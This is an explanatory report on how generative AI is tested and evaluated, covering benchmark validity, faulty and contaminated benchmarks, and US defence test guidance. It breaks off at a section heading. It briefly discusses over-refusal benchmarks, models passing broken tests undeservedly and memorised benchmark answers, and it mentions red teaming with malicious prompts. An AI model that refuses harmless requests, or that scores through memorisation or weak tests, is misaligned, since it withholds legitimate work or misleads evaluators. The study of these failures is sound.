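# Test and evaluation of generative AI: the state of the discipline and defence investment in it

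## What is test and evaluation, and what does generative AI change?

Test and evaluation is the branch of engineering that establishes what a system can do, how reliably and under what conditions, so that people can decide whether to build it, buy it or put it into service. Testing produces measurements, and evaluation judges them against what users need. Armed forces have long kept large organisations for this work. The US Air Force founded its test centre in 1951, partly to reduce an unacceptable rate of aircraft accidents, according to *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study by the US National Academies for the Department of the Air Force (DAF).

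Generative AI systems produce text, code, images or actions on request. The most familiar are large language models, which generate text in reply to a written prompt. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for the department's own test teams, describes the testing of such systems as "still in its infancy as a discipline". (The department has called itself the Department of War since September 2025.)

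### From requirement to judgement

A classical test starts from a requirement, a statement of what the system must do that a measurement can confirm or refute. Testers then choose the conditions, the number of trials and the instruments. They measure, compare the results with the requirement, and give their judgement to whoever must decide. US Air Force programmes set this out beforehand in a master plan, which contains thresholds, objectives, evaluation criteria and decision points, according to the National Academies. A threshold is the least the user will accept, and an objective is what the user would like.

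Consider a radar that must find aircraft, and an AI assistant that summarises intelligence reports for an analyst. The figures below are invented.

| | Radar | Summarising assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Detect a fighter-sized aircraft at 150 km on at least 90% of passes, in clear weather and in rain, with at most one false alarm an hour | Condense twenty reports into one page that keeps every point bearing on the analyst's question and adds nothing that the reports do not support |
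| Test | Fly a target of known reflectivity past the radar at set distances, 100 passes in each condition | Run the assistant on 200 bundles of past reports; experienced analysts compare each summary with its sources |
| Score | Share of passes detected; false alarms per hour | Share of key points kept; share of statements that the sources support |
| Failure | A detection rate below 90% at 150 km, after allowance for chance, or too many false alarms | A missed warning, an invented unit or a lost "not", even in a summary that scores well otherwise |

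An engineer could start planning test flights from the radar column, but the other column leaves many questions open, such as who decides what counts as a key point.

Two systems can get the same score while making different errors. Recall is the machine learning term for the share of true items that a system finds. The glossary of the Department of Defense guidebook also lists it as "probability of detection", the radar engineer's term. Precision is the share of a system's positive outputs that are correct. The F1 score, 2PR/(P+R), is a common way to combine them, where P is precision and R is recall. Suppose one assistant writes summaries with a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.70, and a rival has the figures reversed. Both get an F1 of about 0.82. Yet the sources do not support three in ten of the statements in the rival's summaries, so an analyst would not treat the two products as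 interchangeable. The guidebook notes that for most real missions, decision makers care whether a system misses true items or produces false ones.

Unsupported statements of this kind are called hallucinations. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which contains the Department of Defense's procedures for operational testing of AI, defines hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Testers can use this definition as a failure criterion for the summariser, but it is incomplete, because a summary can be faithful in every sentence and still omit an important report.

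### Developer's test and user's test

Armed forces normally test a system at two stages. Developmental testing is done during design, by or for the developer, to find faults and check that the system meets its specifications. In operational testing, typical users operate the system in realistic conditions so that testers can judge whether it works for its mission. The US Air Force has kept these phases separate for aircraft. A design that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing.

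The radar might reach its 150 km in a developmental test, on an instrumented range with the manufacturer's engineers at the console, but fall short in an operational test with a tired crew and enemy jamming. For the assistant, comparing 200 summaries with their sources is a developmental test. An operational test would have analysts work to a deadline with and without the tool, and compare the accuracy of their assessments. Good summaries could still lead to worse assessments if the analysts stopped opening the source reports.

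Verification establishes that a system meets its specification, and validation establishes that it suits the user's purpose. A radar specified to detect aircraft at 150 km passes verification if it does so, but it may well fail validation if the enemy can launch missiles from 200 km. Machine learning practitioners use "validation" differently. Their "validation dataset" is the portion of data on which developers tune a model during training. The Department of Defense manual distinguishes this from an independent test dataset, which testers withhold from the developers.

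AI researchers have added their own terms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models; the 200 bundles, with their key points marked, would make one. The evaluation harness is the software that gives the tasks to a model, records its answers and scores them. A metric is the formula that turns those records into a number. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. A model might score highly on the bundles because it summarises intelligence well, or merely because it copies opening sentences. Similar doubts remain about many widely used benchmarks.

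In measurement, reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Engineers also use the word for how long equipment runs between failures, but that sense suits software poorly because software does not wear out. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. *The Impact of Generative AI on Test & Evaluation* (Freeman, Robert and Wojton, 2025) gives the example of a team that tries malicious prompts on a chatbot to draw out behaviour that its developers had ruled out.

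### Five assumptions of classical testing

The radar test works because five conditions hold, at least roughly: the requirement is written down, the inputs are bounded, each input has one correct output, the radar behaves repeatably, and the configuration that enters service is the one that was tested. Earlier machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of a programmer's rules, had already undermined several of these conditions, and those problems should be kept separate from the ones generative AI adds.

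**Bounded inputs.** Physical systems have a performance envelope, the limits on speed, altitude, weather or range within which behaviour changes smoothly. The power of a radar echo, for example, falls with the fourth power of distance, so a target twice as far away returns one sixteenth of the signal. Testers who have measured detection at 100, 150 and 200 km can therefore estimate it at 170 km without testing at that distance. They can usually predict from theory or experience where behaviour will stop changing smoothly. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the examples of the speed of sound for aircraft and a delay of about 200 milliseconds for two-way voice links, beyond which conversation deteriorates sharply.

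Machine learning has no comparable theory. A small change in the input can produce a sudden change in the output, and failures may be scattered across the range of conditions rather than concentrated at its edge. Test designs that interpolate between measured points will then overestimate how predictable the system is. The guidebook therefore recommends testing average and worst-case performance separately and searching for failures between the planned test points. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the office that oversees developmental testing, likewise concludes that testers can comprehensively test a system with very many possible states only where they can describe the envelope.

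All of this applied to image classifiers before generative AI. Generative AI enlarges the problem because its input is ordinary language and any documents the user attaches. An analyst with an archive of 1,000 reports could attach about 3 × 10⁴¹ different sets of twenty, not counting the different questions they could ask about each set.

The assumption of a **fixed configuration** was becoming harder to maintain even outside AI. As the US defence department's director of operational testing, Schmidt gave a presentation, *Operational Test & Evaluation Considerations for Emerging Technologies*, that listed the testing of weapons "built to change over time" among his office's five strategic pillars. Machine learning made the assumption harder still to maintain, because developers train a model, evaluate it, field it and retrain it as conditions change. The National Academies concluded that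 the Air Force's clear division between developmental and operational phases fails for systems developed this way. The defence department's developmental test office calls fixed configurations "a thing of the past". Even an unchanged model can get worse as real-world conditions diverge from its training data, an effect known as drift. For the summariser, drift would come from new place names and newly formed units.

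Generative AI poses a further difficulty, largely one of ownership. A commercial supplier may replace the model behind an unchanged product name, and a local administrator can alter the assistant's behaviour by editing its standing instructions. After a change to the radar, testers run regression tests, repeating earlier tests whose results they know, but they may not learn that the assistant has changed. Freeman and colleagues therefore want continuous assessment instead of one-time certification, with monitoring in service and automatic retesting whenever the model changes.

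**Repeatable behaviour.** Noise makes even the radar miss an aircraft on one pass and find it on the next, which is why the requirement gives a percentage. Testers rely on those misses following a stable statistical pattern. Machine learning had already weakened that assumption before generative AI. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that in many such systems, departures from intended behaviour follow no predictable distribution. It also describes a "practical irreproducibility in testing", because testers cannot recreate a field input exactly enough to get the same response. Still, a finished classifier given the same image file twice will normally return the same label.

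A language model usually picks each next piece of text at random, giving more weight to likelier options. The same request about the same twenty reports can produce one summary that includes a warning and another that omits it. This variation is a design feature, and testers can learn little about it from a single run per bundle of reports. Operators can turn off the random selection in many systems, but a trivial rewording of the request may still change the summary. Freeman and colleagues recommend statistical validation over many runs, which multiplies the expert reading that the test requires.

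Traditional testing assumes that each case has one correct output, such as whether an aircraft was present. Testers call this known answer ground truth. Supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, also has ground truth because each test image comes with a label. Other branches of machine learning lacked it even before generative AI. Programs that sort data into clusters often have no labels to check against, and in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, it may not be clear whether a single move was correct until the end of the task.

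So the loss is much more severe for text, though not wholly new. Two good analysts would write different pages from the same reports, and both might be acceptable. A harness that counts the words shared with a reference answer will give a sound paraphrase too low a score, and may pass a sentence that wrongly omits "not". Freeman and colleagues note that the ground truth for open-ended generation may be ambiguous or vast, and they want the test protocol to include expert review and scoring of the outputs. This seems right, but it shifts part of the measurement problem onto the experts, who have to agree on what counts as a key point.

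**A written requirement.** Generative AI departs furthest from its predecessors on the assumption that a system's task can be written down. This is possible for a ship classifier, but people often use generative models for purposes far removed from their training. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, ChatGPT's ability to write computer programs from a plain description somewhat surprised its developers. Testers therefore have to establish both how well a model does the specified task and which other tasks it is reliable for. An analyst using the summariser will eventually use it to translate a phrase or rank the reports by credibility, which no requirement covers. A programme could restore the requirement by locking the interface so that the tool only summarises, but the tool would lose much of what made it attractive.

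Test teams have traditionally checked that requirements are testable in principle. The guidebook extends their job to checking whether the test programme is affordable, because a system that is sensitive to small changes in conditions may need a very large number of trials before the results can support a decision.

### What "immature" means

Developers publish test scores with almost every new model, but the discipline is still immature in four ways. The radar is a fair comparison for each.

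Test and evaluation of generative AI lacks agreed methods. Two competent teams given the same radar and requirement would plan similar tests and very probably reach the same verdict. Nobody can yet expect that of teams testing the summariser, and the US defence department's manual for operational testing of AI excludes generative systems until procedures for them mature. Many research methods are inadequate for defence programmes, according to *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), because separate organisations develop and test the systems.

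Test scores for generative AI are only weakly linked to how useful a system is in practice. A detection range translates directly into warning time, because an aircraft at 900 km/h covers 150 km in ten minutes. No similar formula predicts the quality of an analyst's assessment from a system's recall of 0.9 on archived reports.

In February 2025, the Department of Defense guidebook reported that the department had no published procedures or standards for verifying, validating and accrediting machine learning models of any kind. It left the emerging issues of generative AI to future editions.

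There are also few trained testers. Speaking about testing AI for the Air Force, one speaker told the National Academies committee, "We are not classically trained to do this". Two years later, Freeman and colleagues still recommended that organisations teach their test engineers the fundamentals of AI and data science.

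## Do current tests measure what they claim to measure?

A score of 92% on a reasoning benchmark shows how a model did on a set of questions, but readers usually conclude something about its reasoning. A test has construct validity if such a conclusion follows from the result. This is hardly an issue for the radar, because an instrument can record whether it detects a fighter-sized aircraft at 150 km, whereas reasoning and harmfulness can't be recorded directly. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI evaluators therefore share the problem of social scientists who measure ideology or democracy, and should borrow their methods.

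### From a word to a number

Wallach and colleagues adapt a framework with four levels from political science. The background concept is everything that people mean by a word such as "harmful". The systematised concept is one explicit definition, which states what observable things count as evidence and how they combine. The measurement instrument consists of the questions, instructions to human markers, scoring rules and software that turn evidence into numbers. The measurements are those numbers.

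The main example is a kind of harmful output, text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every way of insulting one. To systematise it, an evaluator chooses specific groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. The evaluator then searches linguistics and social psychology for patterns of language that demean them, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. For each pattern, the evaluator counts how often it occurs in one output. These counts are the indicators, and their sum measures the amount of demeaning text.

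The evaluator starts hiring people and writing code only at the next step, building the instrument. This involves deciding who will do the counting (sociolinguists, members of the groups, or cheaper crowdworkers), writing their guidelines, and programming the addition. The evaluator then gets the measurements by applying the instrument to a sample of the system's outputs, and their meaning depends on how the evaluator drew that sample.

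Keeping the levels separate makes it clear what kind of mistake someone has made. If a disabled reader objects that the patterns leave out the patronising use of "inspirational", the definition has to change. If a bug drops one count from the sum, the code has to change, but the definition may be fine. People who cannot read code can still argue about the definition, as long as it is written down.

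According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers tend to go straight from a broad concept to a test, without first defining precisely what they want to measure. For example, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, give a general definition of a stereotype and rely on crowdworkers to apply it. The definition leaves open whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, so each crowdworker has to decide, and the score combines their judgements.

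Benchmarks of mathematical reasoning usually rest on a concept that is only partly systematised. MATH's developers had problem-solving ability in mind, while FrontierMath's developers, who compiled a set of very hard problems, were thinking of contributions to mathematical research. Evaluators also differ on whether to score the final answer or the steps that lead to it. Suppose a model gives the right final answer to 90 problems out of 100, but 20 of those answers rest on a faulty step (the figures are invented). Its score is 90% if reasoning means reaching correct answers, and 70% if it means reaching them by sound steps. An evaluator who never chose between these definitions can report either figure as "mathematical reasoning". Wallach and colleagues also cite evidence that some mathematical reasoning scores rise with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, which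 should have no bearing on reasoning.

The position paper responds to the objection that existing tests "kind of work" and that everyone uses them. It argues that this was tolerable in research but is not enough once people deploy the systems widely. That is reasonable, but the paper relies on a handful of examples, so it cannot establish how often the step is skipped.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

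Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the 522 and kept the 445 that qualified. For each one, they filled in a 21-item codebook on the phenomenon the article claimed to test, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

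Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the term has several rival definitions or no clear one. "Harmlessness" is a typical example. So only about two in five articles gave a definition that most specialists would accept.

The tasks often differed from the ability that the benchmark was meant to measure. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 27.0% drew at least some of their questions from whatever material was convenient. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that many developers use as a benchmark. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good score therefore does not predict performance on large numbers, where language models struggle. Only 16.0% of the articles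 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.

In the review, two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The figures that needed judgement, such as the share of contested definitions, are therefore less precise than they look. Whether an article reports a statistical test is much easier to identify. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

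A benchmark with a weak definition can still be useful. Bean and colleagues find that GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, is generally valid as a test of primary-school mathematics, but they question the use of its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

### Faults in the questions and the marking

A benchmark can also fail because a question has no right answer or the marking program rejects a correct one. Auditors have recently found many such faults. OpenAI examined two sets of programming tasks in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). The research institute Epoch AI reviewed its own FrontierMath benchmark and listed the repairs in the changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), Truong,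 Tu and colleagues used a statistical method to search nine benchmarks for faults.

| Benchmark | What the auditors examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs; at least six engineers per task | Serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro (731 public tasks) | 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged | 200 broken tasks (AI agents, with a researcher's final judgement) or 249 (five engineers per task) |
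| FrontierMath (350 problems) | An AI-assisted review, then a human one | 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, 42% of the set |
| Nine benchmarks, from school mathematics to medicine | The 50 most suspicious questions in each | Faults in up to 84% of the 50 |

These percentages have different denominators. The 59.4% applies to tasks that a strong model found hard, where an auditor would expect more faults. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, and that is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Likewise, the 84% applies only to questions that already looked suspicious, in the worst of nine benchmarks.

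The faults in SWE-bench come from how it was built. Each task starts from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees the report and the code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests, which the project's developers wrote to check their own solution. In one task those tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. OpenAI calls such tests too narrow, and found them in 35.5% of the audited tasks. In another 18.8% the tests were too wide. For example, one report describes a single error in a mathematical routine, but the developers had fixed three errors together, and the tests check all three.

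If the 82 faulty tasks are impossible, a model that solved every other task would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, and the remaining 2.7 points had little to do with programming skill.

OpenAI advised developers to move to SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, and withdrew that advice five months later. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A pass rate of 80.3% is 587 tasks out of 731, but the lower of the two audit counts of broken tasks leaves only 531 sound ones. So the leading model must have passed at least 56 tasks that the auditors judged broken. Some of these passes are probably undeserved, because some tasks have tests that check too little and accept an incomplete fix. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Other passes may be due to lucky guesses or memory.

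OpenAI's two review methods differed by 49 tasks, so whether a task is "broken" is partly a matter of judgement. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the full set in which 15–24% of tasks were judged unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's estimate of about 30%, but still far larger than the gap between leading models' scores.

Mathematics problems can contain serious errors even when experts write and check them and each has a definite answer, as is the case in FrontierMath. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the final figure after human review was higher. The hardest tier, which had 50 problems, needed 12 corrections and 7 removals. Epoch had already repaired two of that tier's problems in January, according to Epoch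 AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. One had a faulty marking program that had rejected correct answers from five OpenAI model configurations.

Few benchmark owners can afford to have experts reread thousands of questions. Truong and colleagues use the models' own answers to decide which questions deserve a look. They start from the common habit of summarising a model by its average score. If the average really holds all the information about ability that the answers contain, then the answers must follow the Rasch model, a basic form of item response theory, the statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together:

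P(model *i* answers question *j* correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − zⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ is the question's difficulty. A model with more ability is more likely to get any given question right. So, across a large pool of models, those that get one question right should also tend to get any other question right. A question that strong models get wrong and weak models get right breaks this pattern and goes to a human expert.

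The experts confirmed many of the flags. In one GSM8K question, the marking program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In a Thai school examination, scanning software had misread the numeral seven as three, which removed the correct option. A safety benchmark had asked for a story about a scheming technology entrepreneur who was a "bird", slang for a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about an actual bird got better safety scores.

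The method needs answers from many different models (Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations), and it misses some faulty questions. It also assumes that all the questions measure one ability. It can therefore identify questions that do not fit with the rest, but it cannot show whether the rest measure what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

### Contamination and saturation

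Contamination occurs when test questions, their answers or close variants of them are in a model's training data. Even a sound question then loses its value, because the model can reproduce a memorised answer instead of reasoning.

OpenAI suspected that GPT-5.2 had seen SWE-bench Verified tasks in training when it solved 31 that the company had judged almost impossible. One required a new parameter that the bug report did not clearly call for. The model's written reasoning identified roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter, a detail from the public release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models for memorised material, varying its prompts over up to 15 turns per model on every task. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a fragment of the bug report. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details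 of a task from its identification number alone.

GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have leaked them, so OpenAI had a second model check the strongest cases for leaks. The experiment is good evidence that all three models had been trained on some of the tasks. It does not show how many points each model gained as a result, so it can't be used to correct the old scores.

Contamination can happen without cheating. SWE-bench consists of public code, which most developers use for training. Bean and colleagues describe how contamination can also happen more slowly. When a field works for years to raise its scores on one benchmark, it keeps the techniques that suit that benchmark, much as developers can overfit a model by tuning it repeatedly on the same validation data. They report that models do markedly worse on newly written questions similar to those in GSM8K than on the originals.

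The usual precaution against contamination is to keep some questions secret. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems in its hardest tier, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 at least once, including five of the withheld problems. It therefore solved 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of the accessible ones. Contamination would produce the opposite pattern, but eight solutions is a very small sample.

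A separate problem is saturation, where scores bunch near the maximum and the benchmark no longer distinguishes between good models. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the scores that developers published for 117 models between 2025 and April 2026, covering the 158 benchmarks with enough data. The average score, with stronger models given more weight, was about 92% on GSM8K and about 89% on AIME 2025, and developers still reported AIME 2025 results for 61 of the 117 models. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, averaged about 38% and ranked first overall for benchmark health. Developers choose which results to publish, so the true averages may be lower. The index defines health by how well a benchmark separates models, how much room it leaves for higher scores and how widely it is used, so a benchmark could rank highly while measuring the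 wrong thing.

Faulty questions do the most harm in a saturated benchmark, where models score close to the maximum and their ranks may depend mostly on how they handle questions that have no proper answer. Truong and colleagues used labels from human annotators, who judged 88 of 997 GSM8K questions (8.8%) invalid. The average model in Zhu's data gets about the same share wrong. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom on GSM8K to second from the top after the faulty questions were revised.

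### What agreement between benchmarks proves

There is a good case that current benchmarks can show which models are stronger. Different teams write them independently, with different questions and different faults, yet the results largely agree on which models are better. Random error would not produce that agreement. Combining many benchmarks into one index, as Epoch does in its Capabilities Index, reduces the effect of any single benchmark's faults and gives a usable record of progress. Owners can also repair bad questions. After the FrontierMath correction, scores rose but the order of the models stayed broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's announcements. A buyer who only wants to know which model is stronger may therefore not need to worry much about such errors, even when they affect two-fifths of the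 problems.

Much of this defence by correlation is right, and it largely answers doubts about reliability, but validity needs a further test. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set two conditions for a battery of tests. Tests of the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree more closely than tests of different traits do (discriminant validity). The defence by correlation addresses only the first condition.

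Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety, for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it claims to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal. They excluded four benchmarks because they were saturated and four because of formatting problems. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated how similarly the two benchmarks ranked the models.

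Capability benchmarks that claim to measure the same ability ranked models similarly, but so did most of those that claim to measure different abilities. Reasoning benchmarks, for example, ranked models much as knowledge benchmarks did. In a second analysis, Desai and colleagues withheld a fifth of the models' individual answers and predicted them in two ways, using either one ability common to both benchmarks in a pair or a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions by AUC, on which 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Using separate abilities improved the AUC by only 0.011 when a reasoning benchmark was paired with a knowledge benchmark, compared with 0.016 when both were reasoning benchmarks. The models' answers therefore provided no evidence that "reasoning" and "knowledge" were different abilities.

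Larger and newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so scores on almost any two capability tests will correlate across a broad range of models. Height and vocabulary similarly correlate among schoolchildren because both increase with age. A tape measure would rank a school's pupils by vocabulary fairly well, and with excellent reliability, but it would not show which of two children of the same age had the larger vocabulary. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the general factor of overall model capability from their results. Tests might still distinguish reasoning from knowledge among models of similar overall strength, which are usually the models a buyer has to choose between.

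Summarisation was the only capability that stood apart from the rest. An organisation choosing a model for the intelligence-summarising assistant should therefore be wary of relying on reasoning scores or on an index made up mostly of them.

The case for current benchmarks is weaker still for safety. Benchmarks for refusal, bias and unsafe content detection often agreed poorly with others under the same label, and some pairs ranked the models in opposite orders. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. Bias against women in hiring advice and bias against old people in jokes could be different properties that share a name. If they are, a single "bias score" has no clear meaning, which is the complaint Wallach and colleagues make about undefined concepts.

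BBQ is a benchmark of social bias, and its accuracy score is often the only bias result in the documents that accompany commercial models. A typical question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text does not contain enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. In the data, BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. A developer could therefore raise the score by improving a model's reasoning without changing its bias, and readers would mistake the increase for progress on bias.

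Some of the agreement between benchmarks also comes from how they are marked. Desai and colleagues compared how well a shared concept and a shared format, such as multiple choice or free text graded by another language model, predict agreement. Format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for concept. A multiple-choice benchmark of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the free-text tests of refusal. Two benchmarks may therefore agree mainly because they are marked the same way.

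Benchmarks can pass the harder test, as those for "over-refusal" do. Some researchers worried that models trained to refuse dangerous requests would also refuse harmless ones, and built benchmarks to detect this. They started from a specific failure they could describe, and their benchmarks ranked models in nearly the reverse order of the refusal benchmarks, as they intended. Treating refusal and over-refusal as separate abilities improved the AUC by 0.062, the largest gain for any pair of concepts.

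Correcting a test's faulty questions does not settle its validity either, because the test still defines the ability it measures in the same way. Even the correction can be difficult. SWE-bench Verified was itself a corrected version of SWE-bench. In 2024 three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 original problems and kept 500, but two years later OpenAI still found at least 82 faulty ones among them. FrontierMath's corrections seem to have gone better, but they do not address an objection in the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. To make marking easy, the benchmark uses only problems whose answer is a whole number or another compact expression, such as a matrix, whereas research mathematicians spend much of their effort on proofs. A model could answer all 338 corrected problems without showing that it can write a proof.

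## How does the US military test generative AI before using it?

The US defence department employs its own testers, so it does not have to rely on public benchmarks. For major programmes, some of these testers can reject a test plan they consider inadequate. Their procedures were developed for testing aircraft, ships and missiles, and the department has not yet fully adapted them to generative AI.

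### Who does the testing

Five groups share the work, broadly along the lines that the Department of Defense manual of December 2024 lays down for AI.

| Body | Part in testing an AI system |
|---|---|
| Programme offices and test teams in the services | Run developmental tests, often alongside the contractor |
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Approves developmental test strategies for the largest programmes under oversight and advises on others; its developmental test office wrote the February 2025 guidebook |
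| The services' operational test agencies | Plan and run tests with typical users in realistic conditions |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) | Oversees operational tests of major systems and reports on them to the Secretary and Congress |
| Chief Digital and AI Office | Issues guidance and methods for testing AI, and helps coordinate common tools |

DOT&E is the most independent of these. Its responsibilities date from a 1983 law and exist to support weapons that work in combat "regardless of the competing acquisition priorities", according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). At the end of September 2025, the office had 173 systems on its oversight list. A system can be added because it is expensive, is of strong interest to Congress or the department's leaders, or provides a critical combat capability. A chatbot for office work would probably need strong interest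 from Congress or the department's leaders to be added.

### What the guidebook asks testers to do

Department of Defense instructions and manuals contain its requirements, while its guidebooks explain how practitioners can meet them, according to CSIAC (2025), a departmental information centre. The department's February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems is therefore advice. It groups the work by purpose, but a programme would need most of it in roughly the following order.

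Testers help judge whether a system is feasible before anyone designs it. They ask whether enough suitable training data exists, whether the base or vehicle can supply the computing power, electricity and cooling, and whether people could work with the system in the way its planners imagine. Poor feasibility assessments have led to some of the department's most expensive acquisition failures, according to the guidebook. Electricity hardly matters for the assistant that summarises intelligence reports when it runs at a headquarters, but on a ship with no network connection it could limit how large a model the crew can run.

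Testers then compare the developer's targets with the mission. The guidebook uses the hypothetical example of a detector that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contract rewards the developer only for catching attacks, the training process will penalise missed attacks heavily, and the false alarm rate will rise, possibly until the device is useless. To use invented figures, a detector that takes one sample a minute and wrongly reports an attack in one of every hundred samples would raise about 14 false alarms a day. The guidebook suggests training several trial versions with different penalties for each kind of error, to find out which combinations of missed attacks and false alarms are achievable. The version with the best balance on paper may not suit the mission, and developers cannot judge this alone. The summarising assistant has a similar trade-off, because a longer summary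 omits less but takes longer to read.

Because technical scores may not match operational performance, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends revising the metrics as development proceeds.

Testers next examine the data. They check that the labels are correct, that there are enough varied examples and that nobody has planted corrupt ones. They also check that the data covers the mission and that any synthetic examples are operationally equivalent to real ones. The guidebook encourages developers to supply a data card, which describes where the data came from and what they did to it, and a model card, which describes the model's purpose and known faults.

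Once a model exists, testers can measure its performance and search separately for worst-case failures. For that search, the guidebook suggests running tests in sequence, choosing each one based on the result of the last. If the summariser dropped a warning from a long report, for example, a tester might move the warning to other positions, then shorten the report, until the cause was clear. To measure robustness, testers compare a model's outputs for typical inputs with its outputs for slightly altered versions of those inputs.

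Some failures will remain, so the guidebook describes a design called runtime assurance. It pairs the machine learning model with a dependable but less capable alternative, and a decision module switches between them in real time. The module might check whether the current input lies outside the range of the training data, or whether a tiny change to the input would alter the output. Testers then also have to verify that the module detects when the model is unreliable, that the switch happens in time, and that the alternative can do the job. If the alternative is a person, they also have to consider fatigue and attention. For the summariser, the obvious alternative is an analyst who reads the original reports. The decision module is the hard part, because reliably detecting a missing warning is much of the original problem.

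Finally, testers report the remaining risks to the people who decide whether to use the system. They also check that operators can detect undesired behaviour and switch the system off. Each part of the department chooses which authority grants accreditation, the formal approval of a model for a specific use.

The guidebook's section on generative AI fits on one page, in a main text of more than 120 pages. The guidebook also lists generative models among those that may need specialised metrics, and refers readers to a risk profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency. Much of its general advice still applies to the summariser, particularly the advice on the mission and on searching for failures. Its advice on data is harder to follow, because it suits a programme that trains its own model or can inspect how a contractor trained one. A commercial supplier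 may not let the department see its language model's training data. The guidebook warns that contractual rights to the data can affect test planning, so a programme office would have to negotiate for them before buying the model.

### The binding manual

The Department of Defense manual on operational testing, DoDM 5000.101, is binding, unlike the guidebook. It requires an independent test dataset that shares no examples with the developers' data, includes unfamiliar conditions and grows over time. Testers must evaluate the model together with the rest of the system and its human operators, and consider the consequences of its errors. They must also keep testing after the system enters service.

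All of this would be useful for a language model, but the manual concentrates on supervised learning and does not yet cover generative AI. Generative systems can still be subject to operational testing, because the manual's parent policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), covers systems and services that the department buys through its acquisition system, whatever technology they contain. A test agency would have a general duty to evaluate a generative system bought this way, but would have no procedures written for it.

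In March 2026, DOT&E still described an overhaul of test policy, guidance and manuals as future work. The Defense Acquisition University's (DAU's) *Policies and Guides Change Log* has entries up to April 2026 but lists no later versions of the original AI guidebook or the parent instruction. More recent guidance covers other areas of testing. DAU (2025) provides a companion guidebook on autonomous systems, dated September 2025, and the Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026) sets procedures for developmental testing of cyber security.

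### Three official diagnoses

Three studies from 2023 and 2024 help to explain the gap. They found problems of authority, timing and method.

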